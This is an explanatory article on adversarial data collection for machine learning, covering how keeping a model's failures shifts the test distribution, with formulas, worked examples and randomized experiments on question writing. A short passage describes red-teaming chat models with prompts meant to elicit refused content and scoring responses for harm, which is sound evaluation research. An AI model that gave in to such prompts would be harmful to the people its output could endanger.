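# How adversarial data collection shifts the data distribution, and how to test models on both adversarial and standard data

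## What adversarial data collection is and why it changes the data

In adversarial data collection, people build a machine learning dataset by writing examples, seeing how a model answers them, and earning a reward when the model is wrong. Researchers adopted the method in the late 2010s, mostly for language tasks, to make tests harder and to give models something new to learn from. The resulting examples differ statistically from those collected without a model, and anyone who trains on them or interprets a score computed on them has to account for that difference.

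### Training sets, test sets and what a score predicts

A model learns from a training set, which pairs inputs with the answers (labels) it should give. Its developers then score it on a test set held out of training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the convention that anything goes on the training set, and the test set is used to rank the models. *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Potts, gives the procedure in five steps: developers create a dataset from a single process, divide it into training and test sets, develop the system on the training set, evaluate it on the test set only after all development has ended, and report the result as an estimate of how well the system generalises.

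A test set drawn from a single process estimates a model's error rate only for that process. Let e be the model's error rate over everything the process could produce. If the n test examples are independent random draws from that process, the share of errors among them estimates e with a standard error of √(e(1−e)/n). For 1,000 examples and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate is very probably within 1.4 points of the measured one. But a model that accurately answers questions about encyclopedia articles may do badly on hospital discharge letters, and testing it on more encyclopedia questions won't reveal this.

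### The standard and the adversarial distribution

A distribution describes which inputs a process can produce, how often it produces each, and which labels go with them. The standard distribution, written P, is what people get when they collect examples without regard to whether a model gets them right. Ideally, a test set drawn from P is a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in its intended use. For a shop with an automated assistant, P would be the questions customers send, with their correct answers.

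Few tests come close to that ideal. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) treats recording real conversations as sampling from the distribution of a model's uses, but says that fresh, independent samples are very hard to guarantee. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% relied on convenience sampling, while 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for at least part of their items. So calling a test set "standard" often means only that its examples were chosen without looking at a model's mistakes.

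The adversarial distribution, written Q, consists of inputs and labels that people wrote or kept because a model fails on them. Suppose the shop draws 1,000 customer questions at random. 900 concern opening hours and deliveries, and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong. The other 100 require working out a refund, and it gets 30% of those wrong. In total it fails on 18 + 30 = 48 questions, an error rate of 4.8%. If the shop keeps those 48 failures as a "hard" test, refund questions make up 62.5% of the test, compared with 10% of what customers ask.

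Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution people train or test a model on and the one they use it on. The shop's hard test is an example of covariate shift, a relatively mild kind in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. A customer is owed the same refund whichever test includes their question.

In real data, an input doesn't always have one right answer, and the rule linking inputs to answers doesn't always hold across distributions. Language researchers usually assume otherwise without saying so, as Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. For example, the right answer to "Are you open on Sunday?" can change when a shop changes its hours. A recorded answer can also be wrong, so that a correct model counts as failing, and a procedure that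 keeps whatever the model "gets wrong" will keep these examples too.

### Writing against a live model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) describes one version of the procedure in detail. The task was reading comprehension in the format of SQuAD, a popular dataset from 2016, where the answer to a question is a marked stretch of a Wikipedia passage. The adversary model, or model in the loop, is the one whose mistakes determine which examples people write or keep. Bartolo and colleagues used three adversary models in turn, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (all long since superseded), and collected 12,000 questions against each.

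Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Dynabench.QA* includes an example from the resulting data. The passage, from the Wikipedia article on oxygen, lists classes of organic compounds with their formulas, from alcohols to amides. A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the question "Which of the organic compounds, in the article, contains nitrogen?" and highlighted "amides" as the answer. The word "nitrogen" does not appear in the passage, so the reader has to know that the N in the formula for amides stands for it.

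The model then receives the passage and the question and returns a stretch of text as its answer. A program compares this with the human answer using F1, a measure of word overlap. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the human answer and the share of the human answer's words that occur in the model's. If the score is above 40%, the question has failed to beat the model and the worker has to try again. The dataset card does not include the model's answer to the nitrogen question, but it must have scored 40% or less, since only questions that beat the model went forward.

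The last step is to check the labels. Three more workers, none of them experts, tried to answer each validation and test question, and Bartolo and colleagues kept the question if at least one of the three matched the original answer. Even with this lenient standard, they rejected 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The rejected questions included both faulty ones and ones that were merely hard, which this check can't distinguish.

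Adversarial data collection is usually summarized by the fooling rate, the share of submitted examples that the adversary model gets wrong and people get right. Judged by the model's errors alone, workers succeeded 59.4% of the time against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

The overlap rule can count wrong answers as correct, and this affects which questions annotators write. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions on Dynabench, a platform for adversarial data collection. In ten cases, the platform credited the model with a wrong answer. When asked what Eric Fellner was working on, for example, the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the right answer was a sequel to that film. Leaving out the article "a", the two answers overlap by 80%. "New York" and "New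 York City" have the same overlap, and Bartolo and colleagues had set the threshold to allow near-matches of that kind. Because the model tended to give short answers, the three annotators responded by asking questions that needed long ones.

Other projects vary the rules. Kaushik and colleagues collected questions whether or not they fooled the model. They paid workers $0.75 for five questions and a bonus of $0.15 for each one that fooled it, so a worker could double the pay. Adversarial NLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was collected in three rounds, each with a newly trained model for workers to fool.

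### Filtering a pool, and red-teaming

In adversarial filtering, researchers start from a pool of examples and remove those that a model answers correctly, so writers don't need to interact with the model. SWAG and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense, use this method, as does ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an image classifier mislabels. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, combines adversarial writing with filtering. Specialists write the questions, and a question goes forward only if current models answer it incorrectly.

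Filtering can change how often each kind of example appears, as in the shop's 48 failures, but it keeps only examples that were already in the pool. A writer facing a live model can invent inputs that the standard distribution rarely contains. For example, another question about the oxygen passage asks which letter the abbreviation for acid anhydrides begins and ends with. A chemistry student would be unlikely to type that into a search engine. Romero Diaz and colleagues similarly said that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little help in real use.

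Red-teaming applies adversarial data collection to chat models. People or programs write prompts meant to make the model do something it should refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Failure here means harmful behaviour, so there is no answer key. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how testers assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the responses for harmfulness, and compare the results with those of earlier versions of the model or with a threshold. AdvBench, one widely used set, has 520 prompts. Testers often run a fixed set like this on models built after the prompts were written, so the prompts were chosen more because they were expected to make those models fail than because they had been observed to do so.

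Checking the label is also harder because it requires deciding what counts as harmful, and another model often makes that decision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and had people rate them. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. The printed percentages are reversed, but the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings, which fits the counts.

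The adversarial examples in Q are whole questions, photographs or prompts that make sense on their own. In machine learning, "adversarial" can also refer to a tiny change that a program computes to flip a model's output, often a pattern of pixels too faint to see. Some work falls between the two, such as a 2017 test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that Potts describes. They took a SQuAD passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks and added one irrelevant sentence about a quarterback named Leland Stanford. Asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model switched from the correct answer, John Elway, to Stanford. Across such passages, the score of the system that had done best on the originals dropped from 81.1 to 39.4.

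### Why researchers collect data this way

One motive for adversarial collection is that standard tests had saturated. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. That requires a benchmark with room for improvement, and a test can no longer rank models once every serious one scores in the high nineties. By 2020 RoBERTa scored 93.6% F1 on SQuAD, and evidence was mounting that models could do well there by using superficial cues, such as words shared by the question and passage. Adversarial collection leaves room for improvement by construction, because the adversary model starts near zero on the new data.

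Some researchers proposed repeating adversarial data collection for as long as models improve, and called this a dynamic benchmark. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress can stall after a few iterations, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

The other motive is to find rare failures, which seldom turn up in a random sample. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had workers write questions with and without an adversary, then counted the valid questions that a strong model of the day got wrong. The adversary raised the share of such questions from 0.63% to 1.86% and cut the work per failure from 11,537 seconds (a little over three hours) to 4,863 seconds, a factor of 2.4. That saving is useful, but smaller than the method's reputation suggests.

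Harmful failures may be rarer still. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs show no failure is (1−p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of one in a hundred, it takes 299 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. At one in a thousand it takes about 3,000 prompts, and at one in a hundred thousand about 300,000. If the rate were one in a thousand, a random sample the size of AdvBench would show no failures 59% of the time. Random sampling is therefore an impractical way to find such failures in order to fix them.

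### What the search does to the measurement

The procedure that finds the failures also changes what the test measures. Potts gives a second five-step recipe, for adversarial evaluation, in which developers build a new test from examples they suspect or know will be hard. The last step, reporting the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalise, is worded exactly as in the standard recipe. Random sampling supports that estimate in standard evaluation, but nothing supports it in adversarial evaluation unless someone can say how the hard examples relate to the inputs the system will meet.

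Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and how) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The same happened in reading comprehension, where the *Beat the AI* interface instructed workers to avoid words from the paragraph and they complied. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues argue that pay also shifts the data, because workers on a bonus do best by fooling the model quickly and so drift towards the kinds of question it handles badly.

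Adversarially collected data depends even on which training run produced the adversary. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They tested the retrained copies on validation questions written to defeat the original BERT, which by design had answered none of them exactly right. The copies answered 19.7% exactly right on average, so roughly a fifth of the original model's failures were specific to its training run.

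## What selecting examples by a model's mistakes does, in theory

When the shop kept only the 48 questions its assistant failed, refund questions rose from 10% of the sample to 62.5%. The short formula that gives this figure also has some less obvious implications for running a second model, or the same model again, on the remaining questions.

### The selection formula

Start with a pool of examples from the standard distribution P, and write p(x,y) for the probability of drawing input x with recorded label y. Let e(x,y) be the chance that the adversary model fails on that example. The average of e over the pool, E[e], is the model's ordinary error rate. If people keep an example exactly when the model fails on it, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of what they keep:

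q(x,y) = p(x,y) · e(x,y) / E[e]

For the shop's refund questions, p is 0.10, e is 0.30 and E[e] is 0.048, so q is 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.048 = 0.625.

Selection multiplies each example's frequency by e/E[e]. Examples the model never gets wrong disappear. Those it always gets wrong become 1/E[e] times as common, which is 21 times at the shop's error rate and 100 times at an error rate of 1%. A more accurate model can therefore move Q further from P. A model that gets everything wrong leaves the distribution unchanged, and Bartolo and colleagues describe SQuAD, whose questions people wrote without a model, as this limiting case of their procedure.

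The chance of failure, e, can lie between 0 and 1 because a chat model that samples its answers may get a question wrong once and right the next time. A classifier usually gives the same answer every time, but a copy trained from different random starting values may answer differently. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) leave out this variation in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They assume that annotators can sample from exactly the examples that one fixed classifier gets wrong, so e is always 0 or 1, and they call this assumption idealized.

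Some filters average over the variation. One is AFLite, used in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples, then removes any example that more than a set share of the classifiers get right. The formula still applies if we replace e with the chance of surviving the filter.

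### Running the same model again

The adversary scores zero on the failures it has just produced. A second run of the same model scores higher, because some of those failures were bad luck. To find the second run's failure rate, average e over Q instead of P:

failure rate on a rerun = E[e²] / E[e] = E[e] + Var(e) / E[e]

Suppose a model never fails on 80% of the items and fails half the time on the other 20%. Its accuracy on the pool is 90%. The items selected because the model got them wrong all come from the second group, so the model gets 50% of them right on a rerun. Its accuracy on the selected items rises from 0% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

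The variance term measures how much harder the selected items are for the model than the pool as a whole. If the model instead failed on every item 10% of the time, the variance would be zero. The selected items would then be a random sample of the pool, and the model would score 90% on them in a rerun, just as it does on the pool.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) found it in a benchmark that runs coding agents on each task up to three times with a package of written instructions and up to three times without. They used some of the runs to pick out cases in which the instructions seemed to hurt, then measured the same cases on runs they had held back. The average loss fell from 56.2 percentage points to 9.9. They had selected on a difference between two conditions, which is noisier than a plain failure, but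 luck affects both kinds of selection in the same way. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time passes three times running with probability 0.7³ = 0.34, so about a third of such tasks would show no failures in three runs.

Requiring several failures in a row makes the selection more reliable. If people keep an item only after k independent failures, the expected failure rate on the next run is E[eᵏ⁺¹]/E[eᵏ], where e is the model's probability of failing a given item. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of items, fails a quarter of the time on another 20%, and never fails on the rest. It will fail again on 62.5% of items selected after one failure, and on 96% of those selected after three. The drawback is that the items a model always "fails" include those with a wrong answer key.

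Retraining the adversary directly tests the prediction. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT, BiDAF and RoBERTa, and the retrained copies scored 19.7%, 10.7% and 15.7% respectively on the questions written against the original models, so between 80% and 89% of the failures persisted. These scores also provide the baseline for comparing other models. A different model that scored 15% on the questions written against BERT would have done worse than the retrained copies of BERT.

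Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built this variation into their second and third rounds. They trained several RoBERTa models from different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. These models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting test sets, compared with 33% for random guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

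### Why the ranking depends on the adversary

Suppose that, out of 1,000 items from P, model A fails on 100, model B fails on 150, and both fail on 60. On the full set, A scores 90% and B scores 85%.

If the test consists of A's failures, A scores zero and B gets 40 of the 100 right. If it consists of B's failures, B scores zero and A gets 90 of the 150 right, or 60%. The choice of adversary therefore determines which model scores higher.

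Leaving the adversary out of the comparison doesn't solve this. Suppose a third model, C, fails on 200 items, and A fails on only 30 of those. C has the lowest accuracy of the three on the full set, at 80%, yet on A's failures it scores 70% and B scores 40%. In general, B's failure rate on items selected with A is E[e_A · e_B]/E[e_A], so it depends on how much B's failures overlap with A's. A model built from the same pretrained network as the adversary is likely to share more of its failures, and so to score lower than its general ability warrants.

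A and B can swap places only if each solves some items that the other fails. Suppose B also failed all 100 of the items that A failed. Both would score zero on A's failures, and A would still lead on B's failures, 33% to zero. The selection could then hide A's advantage but not reverse it.

Successive generations of models seem closer to this second case. In SWE-bench, where models repair bugs in real software, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reports that two runs by different models disagree on 21% of tasks on average, mostly because newer models solve tasks that older ones could not. Adversarial selection should therefore change the ranking among models of similar strength more than the ranking of new models relative to old ones. It should also rank the adversary and related models lower, as Phang and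 colleagues found when they filtered with 18 different adversaries.

### Label errors pile up among the failures

Suppose a task has two labels and 5% of the recorded labels are wrong. A model gives the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the recorded label is right. It fails on 10% of the correctly labelled items, or 9.5% of the pool. It also appears to fail on the 90% of mislabelled items where it gives the true answer, or another 4.5% of the pool. Label errors therefore make up 4.5/14, or 32%, of its apparent failures.

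For a model that is right 99% of the time, genuine failures fall to 0.95% of the pool, while correct answers marked wrong because of bad labels rise to 4.95%, so label errors make up 84% of the apparent failures. Genuine failures and label errors are equally common when the model's true error rate equals the rate of wrong labels. If the model improves further, label errors become the majority.

A test made of the second model's apparent failures would rank a perfect model below a coin flip, because the perfect model would match the recorded label on only 16% of the items, compared with 50% for the coin flip.

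Human checking reduces the problem, though the checkers have to be very good. If they caught four out of five wrong labels and never rejected a correct one, label errors would still make up 51% of the items selected with the 99% model.

We should therefore expect checkers to reject a growing share of the apparent failures as adversaries improve. In Adversarial NLI, the share that checkers did not confirm rose from 38% in the first round, against BERT, to 51% in the second, against RoBERTa. Some of the unconfirmed examples were probably valid but difficult. Wrong labels that the checkers missed would also have pushed the adversaries' scores below chance, so those low scores are evidence of general weaknesses only to the extent that the checking worked.

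### Inputs without a single right answer

A label error can be corrected, but competent people disagree about the right label for some inputs. Suppose that 70% of annotators would give an input one label and 30% would give it the other, and that the pool contains many copies of it, each labelled by one annotator. A sensible model predicts the majority label every time, so it "fails" only on the copies with the minority label. The filter keeps only those copies, which raises the minority label's share from about 30% to 100%.

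Covariate shift can't describe this change, because the labels attached to an input have changed as well as its frequency. For a given input, the selection formula becomes

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · e(x,y) / Σ p(y′|x) · e(x,y′)

where the sum runs over all the labels y′ that annotators give to x. This equals p(y|x) only if the model is equally likely to fail whichever of those labels the annotator recorded. The condition holds automatically for inputs with one right answer and no label errors, which is the assumption that Kaushik and colleagues found language researchers making without saying so.

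A model that answers less consistently distorts the labels less. If it gave the majority answer 90% of the time, 79% of the selected copies would have the minority label. If it gave the two answers 70% and 30% of the time, as the annotators do, the selected copies would be split evenly between the two labels.

Dataset builders often collect several labels and take a vote. With five annotators per copy, the minority label would win the vote on 16% of the copies instead of appearing on 30%. Voting therefore makes contested items rarer in the selected data, but if the model always gives the majority answer, every contested item selected still has the minority label.

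Checking has a similar effect. Suppose the checkers also split 70/30. Bartolo and colleagues required at least one of three checkers to match the recorded answer, a rule that would pass 66% of the minority-labelled copies. Nie and colleagues asked two checkers and used a third to break ties, a rule that would pass 22% of them.

Importance weighting, which reweights examples from Q to estimate averages over P, can't undo this selection either, because no majority-labelled copies are left to reweight. A model trained only on the filtered data should learn the minority answer on contested inputs and lose accuracy on a standard test, even if every label is one a careful person might give. Mixing in standard data should limit the damage because it restores the majority labels. Annotators should also agree less about selected items than about the pool, and Phang and colleagues found lower agreement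 in the two datasets where they could check.

### Selecting again after each round of training

In each round of a dynamic benchmark, developers train a model, collect its failures and add them to the training data. Shirali and colleagues' theory explains why the first few rounds can work well, and why these benchmarks can stall.

Suppose developers can always train a model whose error rate on its own training distribution is at most ε, say 1%, and that some perfect model exists. The first model trains on P and fails on at most 1% of it. The second trains on an equal mixture of P and the first model's failures. Because those failures make up half of its training distribution, it can fail on at most 2% of them, so both models fail together on at most 0.02% of P. A third model trains on P and both sets of failures in equal parts. If the three models vote, the vote is wrong only where at least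 two of them fail. Shirali and colleagues show that this happens on at most 11ε² of P, or 0.11%, which is about a ninth of the error rate guaranteed for the first model.

To show that further rounds may add nothing, Shirali and colleagues constructed a case in which every model fails on the same small core of examples, plus a different set of others each time. The core makes up at most ε/2 of each batch of failures, so a developer who tolerates an error rate of ε can overlook it in every round. The remaining error is at least ε²/8, which at ε = 1% is one example in 80,000. That is very little, and the construction is a worst case, but they also simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a set of sentence pairs. The error rate of the vote levelled off above zero in both, although they had arranged the data so that zero was possible.

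Label noise makes repetition more harmful. Suppose 5% of the items in a two-label task are labelled by coin toss, and the model also errs on another 1% of the pool. The model's predictions will differ from half of the random labels, so randomly labelled items make up 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the first batch of failures. The next model can't learn random labels either, so the same items are selected again. Shirali and colleagues proved that when the randomly labelled share δ exceeds ε, such items remain a substantial fixed share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Training on this mixture can make a model worse at the ordinary examples. In experiments with many rounds, early gains should therefore fade, and fade sooner where the labels are less reliable.

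### When people invent the inputs

People who write against a live model create their own pool. Let r(x,y) be the distribution of everything they try. The successful attempts then follow the same formula with r in place of p:

q(x,y) = r(x,y) · e(x,y) / E_r[e]

E_r[e] is the share of attempts on which the model fails. The formula describes which attempts are kept, but it doesn't determine how r relates to P. Writers also learn from the model's answers, so r depends on the model.

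After filtering, the shop can still calculate its assistant's error rate if it recorded that the 48 failures came from 1,000 questions. Suppose it instead pays its staff to write questions that fool the assistant, and they find that it mishandles refunds on orders paid partly with a foreign gift card. Perhaps only one customer in 100,000 asks about that, but such questions could make up a fifth of the hard test. To weight them correctly, the shop would need to know how rare they are, and estimating that from a random sample would take several hundred thousand customer questions. Because adversarial writing shifts the distribution, *Dynabench* (2021), the paper on the platform of that name, recommends testing models both on data collected with an adversary and on data collected without one.

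Invented inputs can also be an advantage. Shirali and colleagues point out that standard data collection may give little or no weight to whole families of examples that matter, and writers can supply them. However, their model assumes that annotators return failures in proportion to how common those failures are among all the cases of interest, and writers paid per success have no reason to do that.

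Selection alone can't explain the data Bartolo and colleagues collected. RoBERTa answered 86.9% of SQuAD's validation questions exactly right, so a random SQuAD question would have beaten it at most 13.1% of the time. The workers beat it on 44.0% of their attempts, or about 36% after removing the questions that failed the later check, so they were evidently writing different kinds of questions from those in SQuAD.

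The attempt to fool the model may not be the reason, because these workers were also different people following different instructions. Kaushik and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they randomly assigned workers to write with or without an adversary. They also tested a RoBERTa model that had not served as an adversary. It scored 73.5% exact match on questions from the source of its training data, 32.7% on new questions written without an adversary, 28.6% on a random sample of the questions written against BERT, and 7.3% on those that had fooled BERT.

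Asking new people to write questions lowered the score by 41 points, and giving them a model to beat lowered it by only 4 more. Keeping only the successful attempts lowered it by another 21. Two sets of questions can be equally hard and still ask about different things, so the 4-point drop doesn't prove that people wrote the same kinds of questions when they had a model to beat. But if most of the effect of adversarial collection comes from selection, a model trained on a random sample of adversarially written questions should behave much like one trained on standard questions, and a model trained only on the successful attempts should behave differently from both.

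## A randomized experiment with adversarial and standard question writers

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to groups, so any systematic difference between the groups' questions, or between models trained on them, comes from the collection method.

### How the experiment worked

The experiment had 741 question writers. One group tried to fool BERT, a second tried to fool the newer language model ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same passages for the same base pay, and the two adversarial groups could earn a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

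Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in skill, patience and general knowledge. But the adversarial writers saw a model's answers, were told to beat the model and could double their pay by doing so. The experiment measures the combined effect of these three conditions and doesn't show how much of it would remain without the bonus.

For each adversary, Kaushik and colleagues compared three training sets of equal size. The "fooled" set contained only questions the adversary got wrong. The "random" set was drawn at random from all the questions the adversarial group wrote, whether or not they fooled the adversary. The third set came from the standard writers. Equal size matters because models usually improve with more training data.

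However, sets of equal size don't cost the same. A standard question cost $0.15. If one adversarial question in three fooled the model (a round figure for illustration), each success would cost $0.60, made up of $0.45 in base pay for the three questions and a $0.15 bonus. A team could buy 4,000 standard questions for the price of 1,000 successes. Comparing sets of equal size therefore favours the fooled set if the team has a fixed budget.

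Random assignment also makes the comparison between the random and standard sets more reliable than the one involving the fooled set. The random and standard sets both represent everything their groups wrote, so comparing them isolates the effect of writing against a model. The fooled set depends on what happened after assignment, because writers who fool the model more often contribute more questions to it. Suppose ten people write 50 questions each, and two of them fool the model 60% of the time while the other eight fool it 10% of the time. The two would supply 60 of the 100 questions in the fooled set, so a model trained on it would learn largely from their habits.

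### The questions people wrote

Writers working against BERT asked more questions beginning with "what" and fewer beginning with "when" or "who" than the standard writers did. They also asked more questions that required numerical reasoning, such as counting or comparing quantities in the passage.

Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to the bonus. If a model is good at finding dates and names, question writers rarely earn a bonus by asking about them.

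A second experiment supports this explanation. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) also randomly assigned workers to write with or without an adversary, but had them write four-option multiple-choice questions. They used passages from seven sources, from children's stories to graduate-school entrance exams, and collected 310 questions per source with each method, for a total of 4,340. The adversary was UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets. Workers earned $2.00 per question, plus $1.00 if it fooled the model. After three failed attempts, they could submit a question that didn't fool it.

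Sugawara and colleagues sorted the questions by how much better people did on them than models. The hard questions, where this gap was large, included more "how many" questions and more generic ones, such as "Which of the following is correct?", which could follow almost any passage. Sugawara and colleagues think the generic questions came mainly from the adversarial writers, and that annotators easily learn that numbers tend to fool the model. They conclude that adversarial collection concentrates questions in a few types, in agreement with Kaushik and colleagues. The standard writers' easy questions more often began with "why" and "how".

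The adversarial questions were also harder for models other than the adversary, UnifiedQA, but by less. UnifiedQA answered 72.4% of the standard questions correctly and 27.1% of the adversarial ones, a drop of 45 points. Eight other model versions, all based on RoBERTa or DeBERTa, fell from 81.6% to 67.4% on average, about a third of UnifiedQA's drop. Human accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%. The average model's score fell by between 10 and 18 points for every source.

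Wrong answer keys don't seem to account for this drop. When Sugawara and colleagues kept only questions on which two checkers both agreed with the writer, the eight models' average accuracy still fell from 85.2% on standard questions to 70.5% on adversarial ones. Both checkers agreed with the writer slightly less often on adversarial questions (62.7%) than on standard ones (68.7%).

### What happened in training

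Kaushik and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on adversarial questions instead of standard ones raised its exact match score by 6 to 9 points on adversarial test sets from earlier projects. They also tested models on 12 datasets that other researchers had collected for other purposes, and the models trained on adversarial data usually did worse. On BioASQ, a set of questions about biomedical research, BERT scored 23.5% after training on adversarial questions and 35.1% after training on standard ones.

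That is a loss of 11.6 points, or a third of the standard-trained model's score, from changing only how people wrote the training questions. The models trained on adversarial questions probably learned to handle the kinds of question people write to fool a model, and became somewhat worse at other kinds. If they had learned to read better in general, their gains on earlier adversarial tests should have carried over to most outside datasets, but they did not.

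DROP is the most informative of the exceptions. Its questions, which were also collected adversarially, require arithmetic and other operations on numbers in a Wikipedia passage. DROP counts as an outside dataset because it came from another project, but its content and collection method resemble those of the questions people wrote to fool BERT. The better results on DROP therefore fit the general pattern that adversarial training helps on tests that resemble the training questions. DROP also shows that an outside dataset is not always a standard one, though it often is.

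### Why a random draw beat the successes

Models trained on the random draw from an adversarial group usually did better than those trained only on the group's successes. The random draw includes many questions that BERT or ELECTRA could already answer, but these were still useful for training because each run started from a pretrained network that had not yet learned the task and needed ordinary examples as well as difficult ones.

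The selection formula suggests two further reasons for the difference. Keeping only the questions that the adversary fails removes the kinds it handles well, and it raises the share of wrong labels. We can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from either of these effects, or from the overrepresentation of a few skilled writers.

Chance variation in the adversary's training run explains few of its failures. The BERT that served as adversary scored 0.0% on its own fooled set, by design, and a retrained BERT scored only 8.4%. The retrained model therefore repeated at least nine in ten of the failures, compared with about eight in ten when Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT for *Beat the AI*.

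RoBERTa scored 7.3% on the questions that fooled BERT, close to the retrained BERT's score, even though RoBERTa generally does better than BERT. So the writers had found questions that were difficult for both models, or had recorded answers that neither would give.

As the previous section explained, if selection causes most of the change, training on a random draw from the adversarial group should produce a model similar to one trained on standard questions. The training results only partly support this prediction. Selection did harm, since training only on the questions that fooled the model usually gave worse results than training on the random draw. But training on adversarially written questions also usually gave worse results on the outside datasets than training on standard ones, and the two groups wrote different kinds of question. So writing against a model has its own effect, even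 when researchers keep every attempt.

Anyone who has already paid for adversarial writing has good reason to keep the valid questions that failed to fool the model and record which ones they were. These questions are useful training data, and the fooling rate can't be calculated later without them.

### A similar experiment with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues also assigned workers at random and paid a bonus for fooling the model. They used Wikipedia passages and trained an ELECTRA model on 2,000 validated questions from each method. For their outside test, they used a group of datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on whether question-answering models generalise. The scores are F1, so they aren't directly comparable with exact-match scores.

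| Test questions | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Written against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| MRQA outside datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The gains on adversarial tests agree with those of Kaushik and colleagues. The last row differs from their results, since adversarial training improved the outside score by 6.8 points. It lowered the score on SQuAD, the standard test, by 0.7 points.

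Writers fooled the model less often in the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, which used a much stronger adversary than Kaushik and colleagues did. The adversary was an ELECTRA model already trained on adversarial questions, and only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions were valid and fooled it. At that rate, a training set of 2,000 questions contains about 37 successes. Such a set is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random draw than to their fooled set, so its advantage must come almost entirely from how people wrote when they were trying to fool a model. They took slightly longer over each question than the standard group (a median of 61.5 seconds, compared with 57.2), and may have put in more thought.

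Bartolo and colleagues say that adversarial collection helps more when training sets are small, probably because its examples are more varied. A few thousand standard questions may repeat the same patterns, so adding a small number of unusual ones helps a lot. A larger standard set would cover more kinds of question, so the advantage of adversarial collection could shrink or reverse.

The result could also be partly due to who happened to be in each group. The study had 20 versions of the task, and 1,559 workers contributed to the final datasets, which is about 78 people per version and about 26 questions per person in each training set. Questions by the same person tend to be similar, so 2,000 questions from 78 people carry less information than 2,000 from different people. A gap of 6.8 points is large, but the published comparison doesn't show how much it would vary with different workers.

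Other versions of the task provide a rough test of whether the data is useful because its questions fool the adversary. In most of them, a program suggested questions, which the worker could accept, edit or ignore. In the sixteen versions that used the adversary, the share of questions that were valid and fooled it ranged from 1.86% to 9.53%. The version with the lowest share had the best MRQA score, 58.8, and the version with the highest share scored 55.5. Across all sixteen, the correlation between this share and the MRQA score was about −0.6.

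That correlation doesn't prove that successes do harm, because the suggestions also changed the questions in other ways. But it doesn't support using the fooling rate to measure the quality of a training set. Bartolo and colleagues treat a higher rate as better for training, citing the advantage of adversarial over standard collection. Their outside scores suggest that this advantage came from trying to fool the model, not from the number of successes.

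In both experiments, training on adversarially written questions improved scores on other adversarial tests by roughly 6 to 10 points. The effect on outside datasets can be positive or negative, and may depend on how much training data there is, how strong the adversary model is and how many of the questions fool it.

### How far the findings reach

All the training comparisons here concern one task, finding a question's answer in a passage. Sugawara and colleagues extended the findings about question types to multiple choice, but they didn't compare models trained on adversarial and standard data. They held out each of their datasets in turn, trained DeBERTa on the rest, and tested it on the held-out one. It improved slightly on standard questions but not significantly on adversarial ones. This suggests that the standard questions shared a few more patterns a model could learn, and that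 adversarial writers had partly avoided those patterns.

Kaushik and colleagues also ran only one round. Their writers faced a fixed BERT or ELECTRA model, so they could exploit the same weaknesses from start to finish and had no incentive to try new kinds of question. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) found that standard data was better after four rounds, but adversarial data was better after 20.

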